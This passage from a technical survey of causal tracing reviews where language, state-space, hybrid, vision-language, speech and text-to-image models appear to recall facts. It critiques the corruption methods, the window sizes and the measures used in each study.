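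An experiment complicates this account. In a model they had already edited, the researchers blocked the attention route that carries the date. Blocking layers 2 to 8 lowered their score for temporal consistency from 74.0 to 23.0, while blocking layers 9 to 15, where the traced effect was strongest, left it intact. The date's influence therefore seems to be necessary in layers before the traced peak, perhaps because it changes the subject's state after all. Because the edit may have changed how the model uses dates, the same test on the unedited model would be more informative.

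### The same fact in several languages

Schut and colleagues traced facts about capital cities to similar layers in four languages, but two languages could use different vectors in the same layer. To test whether languages share a representation, the researchers mixed a model's internal state for "the capital of Canada" with its state for the same phrase in Dutch.

If each state is roughly the sum of a part for Ottawa and a part for the language, mixing the states from two languages should leave the Ottawa part unchanged. As predicted, the models' accuracy on such mixtures generally fell between their accuracies in the two languages. The models also tended to answer in English. This supports the idea that the languages share a representation of the fact, with some information about language attached, at least for capital cities.

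### Memorised phrases

Prompts that require no factual knowledge can also have an early and a late site. The Eiffel Tower trace discussed earlier comes from a comparison of about 40 prompts in GPT-2 XL. Some required the model to complete a memorised string such as ".co.uk", others to complete a familiar English phrase such as "From Wikipedia, the free encyclopedia", and the rest to recall a fact such as the capital of Wales. The experimenter noised one token in each prompt and restored one residual state at a time.

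In all three groups, restoration helped first at the noised token and later at the last token of the prompt. The shift from one to the other happened at different depths:

| Kind of prompt | Layers where the effect moved to the last token |
|---|---|
| Memorised strings that aren't ordinary English | About 7 to 13 |
| Familiar English phrases | About 15 to 22 |
| Facts | About 25 to 35 |

We should therefore expect a strong effect at an earlier token followed by one at the end whenever the answer depends on an earlier token and attention has to carry that information forward, so this pattern is not specific to factual recall. The experiment did not restore MLP outputs separately, so it can't show whether memorised strings also depend on middle-layer MLP modules.

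The difference in depth may mean that the model needs more layers to work out a fact than to continue a fixed string. But the memorised prompts were also easier for the model and tended to have fewer words after the noised token. The number of these words made little difference in the examples the experimenter checked. The model's confidence was harder to rule out as an explanation. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.5, about 11 times that of the embeddings, because weaker noise often left the model's predictions on the easy prompts intact. The three groups stayed in the same order when the experimenter moderately raised or lowered this value.

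### How to show the spread

For each prompt, researchers can record the token and layer with the largest effect and report how often that token is the last subject token. Because the largest of many noisy measurements is partly due to chance, they should use half of the noise draws to choose the token and layer, and the other half to measure the effect there. Reporting the median, the quartiles and the share of prompts with almost no effect would also show whether the effect is widespread or comes from a minority of prompts.

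Grouping prompts by relation would show whether the pattern depends on the kind of fact being recalled. For example, a company's name may indicate its country more often than a musician's name indicates an instrument. This analysis would need more prompts than the usual samples provide. ParaRel, the collection from which Meng and colleagues derived CounterFact, has 38 relations, so 1,000 prompts spread evenly over them would give only about 26 per relation.

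Researchers need to compare confident and less confident answers separately, ideally within each relation, so that they don't mistake the effect of an easy relation for the effect of confidence. Before tracing each prompt, they can also test for guessing in two ways: paraphrasing the question, and replacing the subject with an invented name of the same form. If the model still gives the original answer for the invented name, the prompt belongs in a separate group.

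## What does tracing find in Mamba, which has no separate MLP and attention modules?

Mamba is a family of language models that Gu and Dao introduced in 2023. Its layers contain no attention modules and no separate MLP modules, so tracing can show whether the early site depends on the transformer architecture. Sharma and colleagues traced Mamba-2.8b, then the largest model in the family, and compared it with Pythia-2.8b, a transformer of similar size. Both models have an early and a late site. MLP modules in transformers have a strong effect at the early site alone, but no component of Mamba shows this pattern.

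### Inside a Mamba block

Each Mamba layer is a single block that computes one output, *o*, along two paths and adds it to a token's residual state.

One path brings in earlier tokens. A convolution mixes the token's state with those of the three tokens before it, and a selective state-space step then combines the result with a memory, *z*, of the text so far. This memory has a fixed size, and the block updates it token by token. The other path is a gate, *g*, which depends only on the token's own state. The block multiplies the two paths component by component, and an output projection turns the product into *o*. If we leave out normalisation, the steps for token *i* are

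$$c_i = \text{SiLU}\left(\text{Conv}(W_a h_{i-3}, \dots, W_a h_i)\right) \qquad z_i = A_i z_{i-1} + B_i c_i \qquad s_i = C_i z_i$$

$$g_i = \text{SiLU}(W_g h_i) \qquad o_i = W_o\,(s_i \otimes g_i)$$

SiLU is a fixed nonlinear function, and each *W* is a matrix of learned weights. The step is "selective" because *A*, *B* and *C* depend on the current token, which lets the model control what it keeps in memory.

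Without the convolution and the memory, the block would be a gated MLP, a common variant of the MLP module. *Mamba-Shedder* (2025), a paper on compressing these models, describes the state-space step as part of a larger structure that includes a gated MLP. Mamba therefore has most of the parts of an MLP module, but information from earlier tokens flows through the middle of it.

### The traces of Mamba and Pythia

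Sharma and colleagues used 400 facts from six relations, such as which sport an athlete played or where a company has its headquarters. They corrupted each prompt by swapping its subject for another from the same relation, so that the prompt remained ordinary text. For example, replacing Michael Jordan with Pelé changes the answer from basketball to soccer. They restored residual states one at a time, and restored the outputs *s*, *g* and *o* in ten-layer windows.

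Residual states had strong effects in early to middle layers at the last subject token (the early site) and in later layers at the last token of the prompt (the late site). The block outputs *o* showed a similar pattern. The state-space outputs *s* had strong effects only at the late site, like attention outputs in GPT models. The gate's effects were very weak, though stronger at the early site than at the late one.

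The sizes of these effects can't be compared with those in the noised traces of GPT-2 XL, because the corruption, the facts and the measure all differ. With swaps like Pelé for Jordan, the traces also mostly reflect the choice between basketball and soccer.

Pythia is a better comparison because Sharma and colleagues traced it with the same swaps. Its MLP outputs had effects at the early site but not at the late one, so the swaps alone can't explain why Mamba has no component that affects only the early site.

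The Pythia result also bears on the dispute over noise and swaps, since Zhang and Nanda found hardly any middle-layer MLP peak in GPT-2 XL after a swap. The two results may still be compatible, because Zhang and Nanda also found large effects at the first layer. A ten-layer window spans almost a third of Pythia's 32 layers, so it can include the first layer even when centred well above it.

Using the same window for both models puts Mamba at a disadvantage. *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (2024) notes that two Mamba layers typically have about as many parameters as one transformer layer. Mamba-2.8b has 64 layers, so a ten-layer window covers 16% of its depth, compared with 31% of Pythia's. A twenty-layer window might show a stronger effect for the gate.

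### Why the gate may look weak

Multiplication can also hide the gate's contribution. In this invented example, each path carries a single number, and the block multiplies the two:

| Invented example | *s* | *g* | Product | Gain over the corrupted run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted run | 1 | 1 | 1 | – |
| Only *s* restored | 4 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Only *g* restored | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Both restored | 4 | 3 | 12 | 11 |

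The separate gains add up to 5, but restoring both paths gains 11. Neither path looks important alone, although the block needs both.

This affects Sharma and colleagues' attempt to isolate the output projection *W<sub>o</sub>*. They subtracted the effects of restoring *s* and *g* from the effect of restoring *o*. A clear effect remained at the early site, and they attributed it to the projection. But the weights in *W<sub>o</sub>* are the same in every run, and the same subtraction leaves 6 in the example, which has no projection. The remainder is better evidence that *s* and *g* interact at the early site.

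### Severing the paths

Sharma and colleagues also restored residual states at the last subject token while holding *o*, *g* or *s* there at its value from the swapped run. Holding any of the three greatly reduced the effect of restoring states before about layer 27 or 28. Holding *o* reduced it most, followed by *g* and then *s*. As in GPT-2 XL, the early states seem to act through later computation at the same token.

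As expected, cutting *o* does the most damage, because holding *o* fixed also removes any influence of *s* and *g*, and nothing else can change the token's state after the restoration. Comparing *g* with *s* is more informative and shows that both matter.

The result for *s* seems to conflict with the restoration map, where *s* had no strong effect at the early site. Multiplication can explain this too. Restoring *s* has little effect while the gate still has its value for Pelé, but holding *s* at its Pelé value makes the product wrong even when the gate has the correct value for Jordan. The cut also removes more than information from earlier tokens, because *s* includes the current token's own contribution.

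Interference from the held outputs is a particular concern with swaps, because the model computed those outputs for Pelé. They may add support for "soccer" to Jordan's state, which could explain some of the drop.

Restoring states at the last subject token has a strong effect up to layer 46, 72% of the way through the model, and almost none after it. The effect at the last token of the prompt then jumps to 1, which means full recovery. By this point, the last token has the information that separates basketball from soccer. The division between earlier and later layers is sharper than in Pythia.

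Cutting *s* or *o* at the prompt's last token still weakens the effect of restoring states in layers 47 to 50. The blocks just above may still be receiving information, or the held outputs may be bringing in "soccer".

### What is left of the MLP hypothesis?

Meng and colleagues hypothesized both where factual recall happens and which kind of module performs it. The Mamba traces support the claim about location, since residual states have strong effects in early to middle layers at the last subject token. They can't support the claim about MLP modules, because restoring or cutting *o* affects token mixing and single-token processing together.

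We could extend the hypothesis to Mamba by claiming that a model recalls facts through whatever its layers compute at the last subject token. But this version would no longer distinguish retrieving a fact from assembling the subject's name, which was the purpose of comparing MLP modules with attention.

Sharma and colleagues suspect that the early site comes from processing text from left to right. A model can first recognise the whole subject at the end of its name, and recognising it there helps with whatever follows. Mamba fits this explanation, but the diffusion model LLaDA also has an early site, which suggests that reading direction isn't the only cause.

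They also tested how easily the answer can be read from the subject's state. For each relation, they replaced the rest of the model's computation with a linear function estimated from five examples. This function retrieved more than half of the facts for 10 of 26 relations in Mamba and 11 in Pythia. For those relations, the state contains the answer in a fairly simple form. The others may need more complex processing, and both models did poorly on relations with many possible answers.

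### Blocking the flow of information

Another way to study the route from subject to answer is to block it in a clean prompt, without noise or a swap. Sharma and colleagues did this for 700 facts, ten layers at a time, by replacing the input to the convolution at chosen tokens with an average from Wikipedia text.

Blocking the subject tokens lowered the answer's probability when done in the earliest layers, where the model has to combine the parts of the name, and again when done around layers 43 to 48. This second drop agrees well with the jump that restoring states produced after layer 46. Blocking only the last subject token lowered the probability most around layers 20 and 21, a third of the way through the model and about the same relative depth as layer 15 in GPT-2 XL.

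This method blocks information from a token to all later tokens, so it can't show which later tokens depended on that information. Sharma and colleagues tried to cut the connection between two particular tokens, but the convolution also copies a token's information into the next three positions, so Mamba could often still use information from the token they had tried to block.

Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025), in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, cut individual connections anyway. In the state-space step, the contribution of token *k* to a later token *q* is

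$$C_q\left(\prod_{i=k+1}^{q} A_i\right) B_k c_k$$

They removed such terms in nine-layer windows, using 672 CounterFact facts that all their main models completed correctly. In Mamba, Mamba-2, Falcon-Mamba and GPT-2, blocking the flow of information from the subject to the last token did marked damage in late-intermediate layers. This supports Sharma and colleagues' finding of late transfer and extends it to newer versions of Mamba.

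Endy and colleagues defend the simple cut because it reproduces results known from transformers. This argument is partly circular if the aim is to find out whether the two architectures work alike. The cuts may also understate how much the model depends on the subject, because the convolution still lets some information through.

The architectures differed more in how they used the relation. GPT-2 depended on information flowing from the relation's words to the last token in very early layers, whereas the Mamba models depended on this flow in later layers. Sharma and colleagues had instead found an effect in early to middle layers, where blocking the words outside the subject cut the answer's probability by up to half. Both findings can be right, because Sharma and colleagues' intervention also blocks exchanges between words in the middle of the prompt, which Endy and colleagues leave intact.

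Endy and colleagues also sorted the block's features by how slowly they fade from memory. A feature that keeps 90% of its value at each token still has about 35% after ten tokens, while one that keeps 30% has less than 0.001%. Removing the slowest-fading third of the features had nearly the same effect as blocking the whole flow from the subject, while removing the fastest-fading third had little effect. We would expect this if information has to persist across several tokens to reach the end of the prompt.

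In Mamba-1, blocking the last token's connection to itself in the final nine layers raised the right answer's probability to nearly 1, however unlikely that answer had been before. Endy and colleagues don't explain why, but the result means that the size of a change in probability is a poor measure of how much factual information a connection carries.

These cuts test how information moves between tokens, so they provide little evidence about what happens at the early site. Endy and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't explain the gate or the convolution.

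### Other recurrent models

*RWKV* (2023), which introduced another recurrent language model, includes a trace with noise for one fact, that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. According to the paper, the model retrieves the fact in layer 4 just after "The Eiffel", carries it forward mainly in layer 20, and passes it to the last layer at the final word, "of". The order resembles that of the early and late sites, though the early effect comes before the end of the name. But this is a single prompt, and the state in layer 4 might only identify the tower, not retrieve its location.

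Work on other tasks suggests that patching is useful in Mamba, but it doesn't settle where Mamba recalls facts. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) adapted patching methods to a 370-million-parameter model that had to work out which of two people receives an object. *Towards Universality* (2024) patched the state-space memory in a small Mamba model and found that layer 17 mattered most for continuing a repeated sequence. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) found that no single group of activations was enough to produce the behaviour it studied, and concluded that Mamba's computation is distributed.

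### Hybrids of attention and recurrence

Many newer models combine recurrent layers with some attention. *The Key Handoff* (Kale, Baser and Vishwanath, 2026) studied how such hybrids answer questions from facts in the prompt. For example, if the ball belongs to Alice and Alice is in the garden, the model has to find "Alice" before it can say where the ball is. The researchers copied the last token's state from one prompt into another and checked which place the model then favoured.

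In four hybrids, recurrent layers carried the name forward, and an attention layer used it to find the place. Only four of Nemotron-H's 52 layers are attention layers, but they accounted for 95% of the step from name to answer. Later recurrent layers could sometimes retrieve information too. In some hybrids, writing a different fact into these layers' memory multiplied the odds of the corresponding answer by 1.3 to 2.7.

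Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, found a similar division in Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B. The models retained 64% to 98% of their accuracy at looking up exact items when they had only what attention had stored from the context. Their accuracy fell to zero when they had only the recurrent state, although they still largely followed an instruction about which language to use. *Balancing Memory Pathways* (2026) reports that attention in Qwen3.5 contributes more to answering retrieval questions, and recurrence more to predicting ordinary text.

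All three studies test information in the prompt, whereas causal tracing of factual recall concerns facts learned in training. The studies make it plausible that attention would also perform the late transfer of a stored fact in a hybrid model, but they don't show where the model would recall it. Nemotron-H would be a good model for finding out because it has separate MLP and recurrent layers. An experimenter could restore the output of each kind of layer at the last subject token and see whether the early effect comes mainly from the MLP layers, as in GPT models, or from the recurrent layers too.

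## How is tracing done when the input includes images or speech?

A text prompt names its subject in a few tokens, so an experimenter knows which ones to corrupt. Given a photograph of the Space Needle, LLaVA cuts it into small square patches, turns them into vectors with the CLIP image encoder, and projects these into 576 visual tokens, which its language model processes before the question. None of these tokens names the subject, so the experimenter has to decide which ones represent it and how to corrupt them.

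*A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (2025) describes the use of causal tracing in such models as still relatively limited. The existing studies corrupt different things, so their maps differ.

### Noise on hundreds of image tokens

Basu, Grayson and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models*, first tried the standard procedure. They added noise to the visual tokens (576 in LLaVA, 729 in multimodal Phi-2, a smaller model of similar design) and to the words that refer to the picture, such as "this director", then restored MLP or attention outputs in ten-layer windows. On average, none of these restorations recovered the answer, and they concluded that adding noise to so many tokens makes clean behaviour hard to restore.

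This is plausible for restorations at the visual tokens, because the tower may cover a hundred of them in a picture, and restoring one leaves the others noisy. In a text prompt, one restored state at "le" can be enough to identify the tower.

But two later studies did obtain traces from noised images in LLaVA. In *Causal Tracing of Object Representations in Large Vision Language Models*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) added noise to 500 photographs and asked LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen-VL-Chat whether a certain object was present. They restored tokens in groups, such as all the visual tokens showing the object, and measured how much of the probability of "yes" returned. Restored states mattered at the visual tokens in roughly the first ten layers and at the prompt's last token from about layer 18. Attention outputs at the last token had a strong effect in the middle layers. Answering the question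 requires no stored fact, so these results show how information about an object moves through the model, not where the model recalls facts.

Venhoff and colleagues studied factual questions by adding noise to the image tokens. They chose the noise strength for each model, from one to ten standard deviations of the embeddings, and estimated each module's effect from gradients. Three LLaVA models had a late site at the last token but no early site, although the language models they started from had both. Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B had both sites even when the subject appeared only in a picture, so noise on image tokens doesn't always hide an early site.

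The late site also makes the blank map of Basu and colleagues harder to explain. Information from the picture has to reach the last token before the model can answer, so restoring attention outputs at that token should usually recover something. They don't report how strong the noise was in the failed trace. Noise of the wrong strength seems a more likely cause than a general limit on noising images.

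### Replacing the words that point to the picture

Basu and colleagues instead keep the same picture and change the question. In the clean run, LLaVA receives a picture of the Space Needle and the question "Which city is this building located in?" In the corrupted run, "Taj Mahal" replaces "this building". The question can now be answered without the picture, and the probability of "Seattle" falls. They then restore MLP or attention outputs from the clean run, one token and one window of layers at a time, and record how much of the lost probability is recovered.

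With this form of subject swap, the trace can detect effects only at the replaced phrase or after it. The picture comes before the question, and tokens can't attend to later ones, so the visual tokens have identical states in both runs and restoring them changes nothing.

The researchers adapted many of the questions from Meng and colleagues' factual prompts, replacing the subject's name with a phrase such as "this building" and adding a picture of the subject. For comparison, they traced the text versions in Vicuna-7B, a version of LLaMA that is LLaVA's language-only counterpart.

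| Model | Input | MLP layers with strong effects | Window needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B | Picture and question | 1 to 4 | One layer |
| Vicuna-7B | Text that names the subject | 4 to 7 | Five layers |
| Multimodal Phi-2 | Picture and question | Early layers | One layer |

A one-layer window was enough for individual examples in LLaVA, but the researchers used a three-layer window for their averages because the results were more consistent. Early attention outputs also had an effect, but a weaker one in the one-layer traces. Basu and colleagues conclude that multimodal models retrieve facts from fewer and earlier layers than language models do.

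### Does the shift come from the model or from the corruption?

Basu and colleagues say they applied their method to both models, so the comparison isn't simply between noise and replacement. But the words replaced for Vicuna are a name, which the model has to assemble and recognise, while those replaced for LLaVA are "this building", two common words that need much less processing.

Restoring the early MLP outputs at "this building" may only give later layers the information that the question is about the picture. The picture is uncorrupted in the restored run, so later layers can identify the Space Needle in it and produce the answer "Seattle". The trace would then show a strong effect in layers 1 to 4 even if those layers had retrieved nothing about Seattle.

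This would also explain why one layer is enough, since identifying two ordinary words takes little computation. Zhang and Nanda's subject swaps in GPT-2 XL gave a similar early-layer map. The different window sizes also make it harder to compare the positions in LLaVA and Vicuna.

Some of Basu and colleagues' own results also suggest that the early, narrow pattern depends on which words the experimenter replaces. They also used questions with a second condition in the text, such as "Name a movie directed by this director in 2006". When they traced the effect at the text condition, it covered early and middle layers and appeared only with windows of at least six layers. The effect was therefore broader and needed a larger window, as in Vicuna, even though the model was still LLaVA and the input still included a picture.

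In independent experiments that corrupted the picture itself, Venhoff and colleagues also found no early site in LLaVA at the question's words. They trained linear classifiers to identify the pictured object from the average state of the question's tokens. Accuracy stayed poor until the middle-to-late layers in the LLaVA models but was high throughout in Gemma and Qwen. If the state at "building" doesn't yet identify the building after layer 4, the MLP modules up to that layer can't look up its city.

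That evidence has gaps. Averaging over all the question's tokens could dilute information held at a single word. The classifiers distinguished 50 kinds of object, not named landmarks, and were trained on only about ten pictures of each. The failure to find an early site also rests on gradient estimates, which are approximate.

In another experiment, Venhoff and colleagues took MLP outputs that the language-only models had computed for a subject's name and inserted them into early layers of the LLaVA models. They tested this on questions that the language-only model had answered correctly and the LLaVA model had not. The insertion corrected about 35% of the answers, compared with 16% when they chose the position at random. LLaVA's later layers can evidently use such outputs, which suggests that its early layers often fail to produce them when the subject is in a picture.

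Basu and colleagues support their interpretation by editing facts in early MLP layers of LLaVA. But edits to middle and late layers also had some success, so the editing results don't establish where recall normally happens.

Using a different picture in the corrupted run would separate the two explanations. The experimenter would combine "Taj Mahal" with a picture of the Eiffel Tower, then restore the early outputs the model had computed at "this building" for the Space Needle.

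| What the restored outputs contain | Expected answer with the Space Needle picture | Expected answer with the Eiffel Tower picture |
|---|---|---|
| The city | Seattle | Seattle |
| Only that the question is about the picture | Seattle | Paris |

A second check would be to trace LLaVA on the text prompts, without a picture. If the effect then appeared in layers 4 to 7, as in Vicuna, multimodal training would not have moved it. Until someone runs such tests, the replaced phrase explains the shift at least as well as a change in how the model recalls facts.

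### Corrupting the picture in BLIP

Unlike LLaVA, BLIP keeps the image vectors outside the text sequence. Its twelve-layer question encoder uses cross-attention to bring information from those vectors into the question's tokens, and a twelve-layer decoder then produces the answer.

Palit, Pandey and colleagues (2023) built the first causal tracing tool for BLIP in *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability*. They traced questions about colour, such as "What is the color of the animal?", because BLIP answered 80% of these correctly but only 26% of questions about location and 3% of those about number. BLIP tended to write numbers as digits, which the scoring counted as wrong. Because the traced questions were about colour, the trace tests perception rather than factual recall.

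For each picture, they drew a "single instance of noise" from a Gaussian distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 5, and multiplied all 577 image vectors by it. If this instance is a single number, it only stretches or shrinks the vectors and reverses their direction in about 42% of draws, so the content of the picture would survive in distorted form. If it is a vector, every patch undergoes the same distortion. In either case, the method differs from the usual procedure, which adds separate noise to each token.

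Palit and colleagues chose the standard deviation of the noise by trying values from 0.1 to 30 on 200 questions, with ten runs each. The average effect, normalised by the probability lost, fell as the noise grew. They settled on 5 as a compromise between noise so weak that restoration is trivial and noise so strong that restoration is impossible.

In the question encoder, only restored states in the last layer had much effect. In the decoder, the last three layers mattered most. Palit and colleagues suggest that BLIP may process the picture and the question separately until the end, or that the final layers override what the earlier ones contribute.

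The architecture favours the second explanation. Noise enters GPT-2 XL only once, at the embeddings, whereas the question's tokens in BLIP can draw on the corrupted picture repeatedly through cross-attention. A state restored after the fourth layer passes through eight more layers that can add corrupted information, while a state restored after the last layer passes through none. The map could therefore highlight the final layer even if BLIP normally combined picture and question much earlier.

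### Replacing the picture with a similar one

Golovanevsky and colleagues swap pictures instead of adding noise. They took their picture pairs from three labelled collections. One covers subjects, actions and objects, another covers the states of things (such as a modern or an ancient building), and the third covers facial expressions. Each question offers two answers, for example "Is this person feeling happy or angry?", and the second picture in the pair fits the wrong answer.

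The question is the same in both runs, so the researchers can restore states at the question's words without matching patches between two pictures. From each collection, they traced 500 questions that BLIP had answered correctly. They put the right answer first in half of them so that a preference for one position wouldn't affect the average.

Photographs that share all but one label can still differ in their backgrounds. As a check, the researchers used an image generator to repaint part of a picture, for example turning the sand under a seated man into a chair. The resulting maps closely resembled those from the photographs, including the effects in BLIP's middle MLP layers that had not appeared with noise.

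These traces don't locate stored facts either. The question already contains the right answer, so an effect at "happy" can come from matching the word with the face. In LLaVA, the strongest effects appeared at "Assistant:", the end of the prompt, where the model has to collect information before it answers.

The same approach could test factual recall. The experimenter would keep the question "Which city is this building located in?" and replace the Space Needle in the picture with the Eiffel Tower. Unlike phrase replacement, this would remove the clean picture from the corrupted run, so restoring "this building" alone couldn't bring "Seattle" back.

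### Do the important patches show the object?

To corrupt only the subject of a picture, an experimenter needs to know which image tokens represent it. The obvious choice is the patches that show the object. Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026) tested this choice in *Where To Look?* by tracing image encoders.

They began with CLIP, which scores how well a picture matches a caption such as "the lady with the blue shirt". They corrupted the picture, restored one patch's state at one layer, and measured the share of the lost score that returned. They then compared this share with the overlap between the patch *P* and a box *B* drawn around the object:

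$$\text{IoU}(P, B) = \frac{|P \cap B|}{|P \cup B|}$$

Across 100 samples, the correlation was 0.062. The researchers repeated the test on six larger models with two corruptions, blur and a diffusion-based one. The latter is named after diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step.

| Model | Correlation with diffusion-based corruption | Correlation with blur |
|---|---|---|
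| DeepSeek-VL | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.091 | 0.029 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 0.042 | −0.022 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.051 | 0.046 |
| InternVL | 0.040 | 0.012 |
| SmolVLM (one run) | 0.001 | −0.002 |

Even the highest of these correlations accounts for less than 1% of the variation. The correlations are this low even though some patches are influential. In Qwen-2.5, the most influential patch recovered 54% of the lost score on average with diffusion-based corruption and 80% with blur. The type of corruption therefore changes the size of the effects, but the correlation with the object's position stays close to zero.

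However, the overlap measure gives low scores to patches inside large boxes. A patch entirely inside a box the size of 20 patches scores only 1/20, or 0.05. Kumar S and colleagues cite a patch that recovered 0.718 of the score with an overlap of 0.049 as an example of poor alignment, but a patch entirely inside the object's box could have that value. If the researchers pooled pictures with different box sizes, the effect of box size on the overlap scores would weaken the correlation. Recording only whether each patch lies inside the box would be a better test.

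Some mismatch is still likely. Several of CLIP's other influential patches did not overlap the box, and patches in the encoder attend to one another, so information about the lady can move to background patches. Basu and colleagues found something comparable in LLaVA when they measured how much each visual token contributes to the question's words through attention. The largest contributions came from roughly the last 36 of the 576 tokens. If the encoder lists a 24-by-24 grid row by row, these tokens cover the bottom row and a half of every picture, wherever the building stands. A large contribution doesn't prove that a token carries useful information, but position in the picture is clearly an unreliable guide to what a visual token contains.

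### Spoken prompts

Speech is closer to text than images are, because the words arrive in order and the subject occupies a continuous stretch. SpiritLM extends Llama 2 to speech by converting audio into discrete tokens. Modica and colleagues traced this model to see whether the pattern of factual recall found with typed prompts also appears with spoken ones.

They used a speech synthesiser to turn the factual prompts of Meng and colleagues into audio and kept those that SpiritLM completed correctly or nearly so. To find the subject in each recording, they used a program that aligns the audio with its transcript. The program estimates which letter each short slice of audio represents, then finds the most probable match between the slices and the transcript, which gives a start and end time for every word. Multiplying the subject's start and end times by the number of speech tokens per second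 gives the positions of the tokens to corrupt.

The researchers then added noise to the subject's speech tokens and restored layer states, MLP outputs or attention outputs. They grouped the effects by the corresponding text tokens, so that "last subject token" meant the same thing for typed and spoken prompts, and averaged them over 754 prompts.

With typed prompts, SpiritLM's map was nearly identical to that of the Llama 2 model it started from. With spoken prompts, the effects were much smaller and more spread out, although MLP and attention outputs still had some effect around the subject. Modica and colleagues conclude that the mechanisms of factual recall carry over only partly to speech.

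The weaker trace could also come from the measurement. The effects are plain differences in probability, so they shrink if SpiritLM is less confident about spoken prompts. A single speech token also contains much less of a name than a text token. At 25 speech tokens per second, for example, "Space Needle" spoken in 0.8 seconds would take about 20 tokens, compared with three text tokens in GPT-2 XL. Restoring one of the 20 would leave nearly all of the name noisy.

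Restoring all the speech tokens of a word together and dividing by the total effect would make the comparison fairer. Modica and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the loss comes from the experimental conditions or from how the model relates speech to text. They also tested only one speech model, with synthetic voices. When a speech recogniser transcribed the recordings, 19% of the words were wrong, and proper nouns, which are often the subjects of the prompts, are especially difficult.

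### What takes the place of the last subject token?

Pictures and speech have no exact equivalent of the last subject token, the first that can attend to a whole name.

| Input | What the experimenter corrupts as the subject | Nearest equivalent of the last subject token |
|---|---|---|
| Text | The tokens of the name | The last piece of the name |
| Speech in SpiritLM | The speech tokens aligned with the name | The speech tokens aligned with the name's last text token |
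| Picture in LLaVA, with noise | All 576 visual tokens | The last visual token, usually a corner of the picture |
| Picture in LLaVA, with phrase replacement | "this building" | "building", which doesn't identify the subject by itself |
| Picture in BLIP | All 577 image vectors, or the whole picture | None, because every word of the question can draw on the picture |

The last sound of a spoken name is the closest equivalent to the last subject token in text, although a model might recognise a long name before then. In LLaVA, the last visual token is the first that can attend to the whole picture inside the language model, but earlier visual tokens may also contain the subject because the image encoder has already exchanged information between patches. With phrase replacement, "building" takes the position the name would have in a text prompt, but the model must first get the subject's identity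 from the picture.

A weak effect at one image or speech token is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks an early site. Venhoff and colleagues found the early site in Gemma and Qwen by combining the effects of all the image tokens. To compare kinds of input, an experimenter could ask the same model the same question with the subject typed, spoken or pictured, swap the subject in each case, and restore all of its tokens together. This would show the depth at which the subject's tokens carry the fact in each case, but not which image or speech token has the same role as "le" in text.

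## Where does tracing place knowledge in text-to-image diffusion models?

Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, applied causal tracing to Stable Diffusion v1.4, an openly available model that turns captions into pictures. After adding noise to the caption, they could bring back the missing content by restoring any of several layers in the part of the model that draws the picture. In the part that reads the caption, only one state had this effect when restored. Not all later image models share that single state.

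### From a caption to a picture

Stable Diffusion consists mainly of a text encoder, which turns the caption's tokens into vectors, and a denoising network called a UNet. The UNet starts from a grid of random noise and gradually removes it over many steps until a picture remains. Its down-blocks shrink the image, its mid-block processes the small version, and its up-blocks enlarge it again.

The caption enters the UNet only through cross-attention layers, which let each region of the image use the caption's vectors. Self-attention layers pass information between regions, while feedforward and ResNet layers process the image.

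At every step, the UNet makes one prediction with the caption and one without it, and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon(z_t, c) + \alpha\left(\epsilon(z_t, c) - \epsilon(z_t)\right) = \epsilon(z_t) + (1+\alpha)\left(\epsilon(z_t, c) - \epsilon(z_t)\right)$$

Here *z* is the unfinished image at step *t*, *c* is the set of vectors encoding the caption, and α is the guidance strength. Guidance multiplies the caption's contribution by 1 + α, so restoring even a small part of it can visibly change the picture.

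Tracing a text-to-image diffusion model involves two kinds of noise. The model generates each image from starting noise, which must be the same in the clean, corrupted and restored runs because different starting noise would give a different picture even with the same caption. The experimenter adds the second kind to the caption's word embeddings to corrupt them.

### Restoring one layer at every step

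Basu, Zhao and colleagues add Gaussian noise to the words that name the attribute they want to trace, such as "apple" for an object or "Van Gogh" for a style. They then restore one of the UNet's 70 layers by copying its output for the whole image from the clean run at every denoising step.

The text encoder has 12 blocks, each with a self-attention layer and an MLP layer. It processes the caption once, before denoising starts, so here the researchers can restore one layer's output at one token, much as in GPT-2 XL.

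A picture has no answer token whose probability they could measure. They use CLIP-Score instead, which compares CLIP's vector for the picture with its vector for the caption, and define the effect of restoring a layer as

$$\text{AIE} = \left|\,\text{CLIPScore}(x_{\text{restored}}, c) - \text{CLIPScore}(x_{\text{corrupted}}, c)\,\right|$$

where *x* is the finished picture and *c* now stands for the caption itself. Because the corrupted picture is the same for every layer, they drop the second term and rank layers by the restored picture's score. This also avoids a flaw in the formula, whose absolute value would credit a layer for making the picture worse. But the score alone doesn't show what share of the lost content came back.

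To decide which layers count as causal, the researchers had people judge, for ten captions per attribute, whether restored pictures were faithful to the caption. They kept the layers that gave faithful pictures for all ten captions, averaged each layer's CLIP-Score, and used the lowest average as the cut-off for a larger set of 168 captions about objects, 560 about style, 560 about colour and 56 about actions. The number of causal layers therefore depends on a cut-off drawn from very few captions. The researchers left viewpoint and number out of the main analysis because Stable Diffusion often got them wrong even in the clean run.

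### Different layers for different attributes

Causal layers appeared throughout the UNet, most densely in the up-blocks, and they differed between attributes.

| Attribute | Example caption | A layer that restored it | A layer that did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | A photo of an apple in a kitchen | A ResNet layer in the second down-block | The first cross-attention layer |
| Style | A bicycle in the style of Monet | The first self-attention layer | A cross-attention layer in the third down-block |
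| Colour | A blue car | A feedforward layer in the second down-block | The mid-block's feedforward layer |
| Action | A giraffe eating | The mid-block's cross-attention layer | A cross-attention layer in the third down-block |

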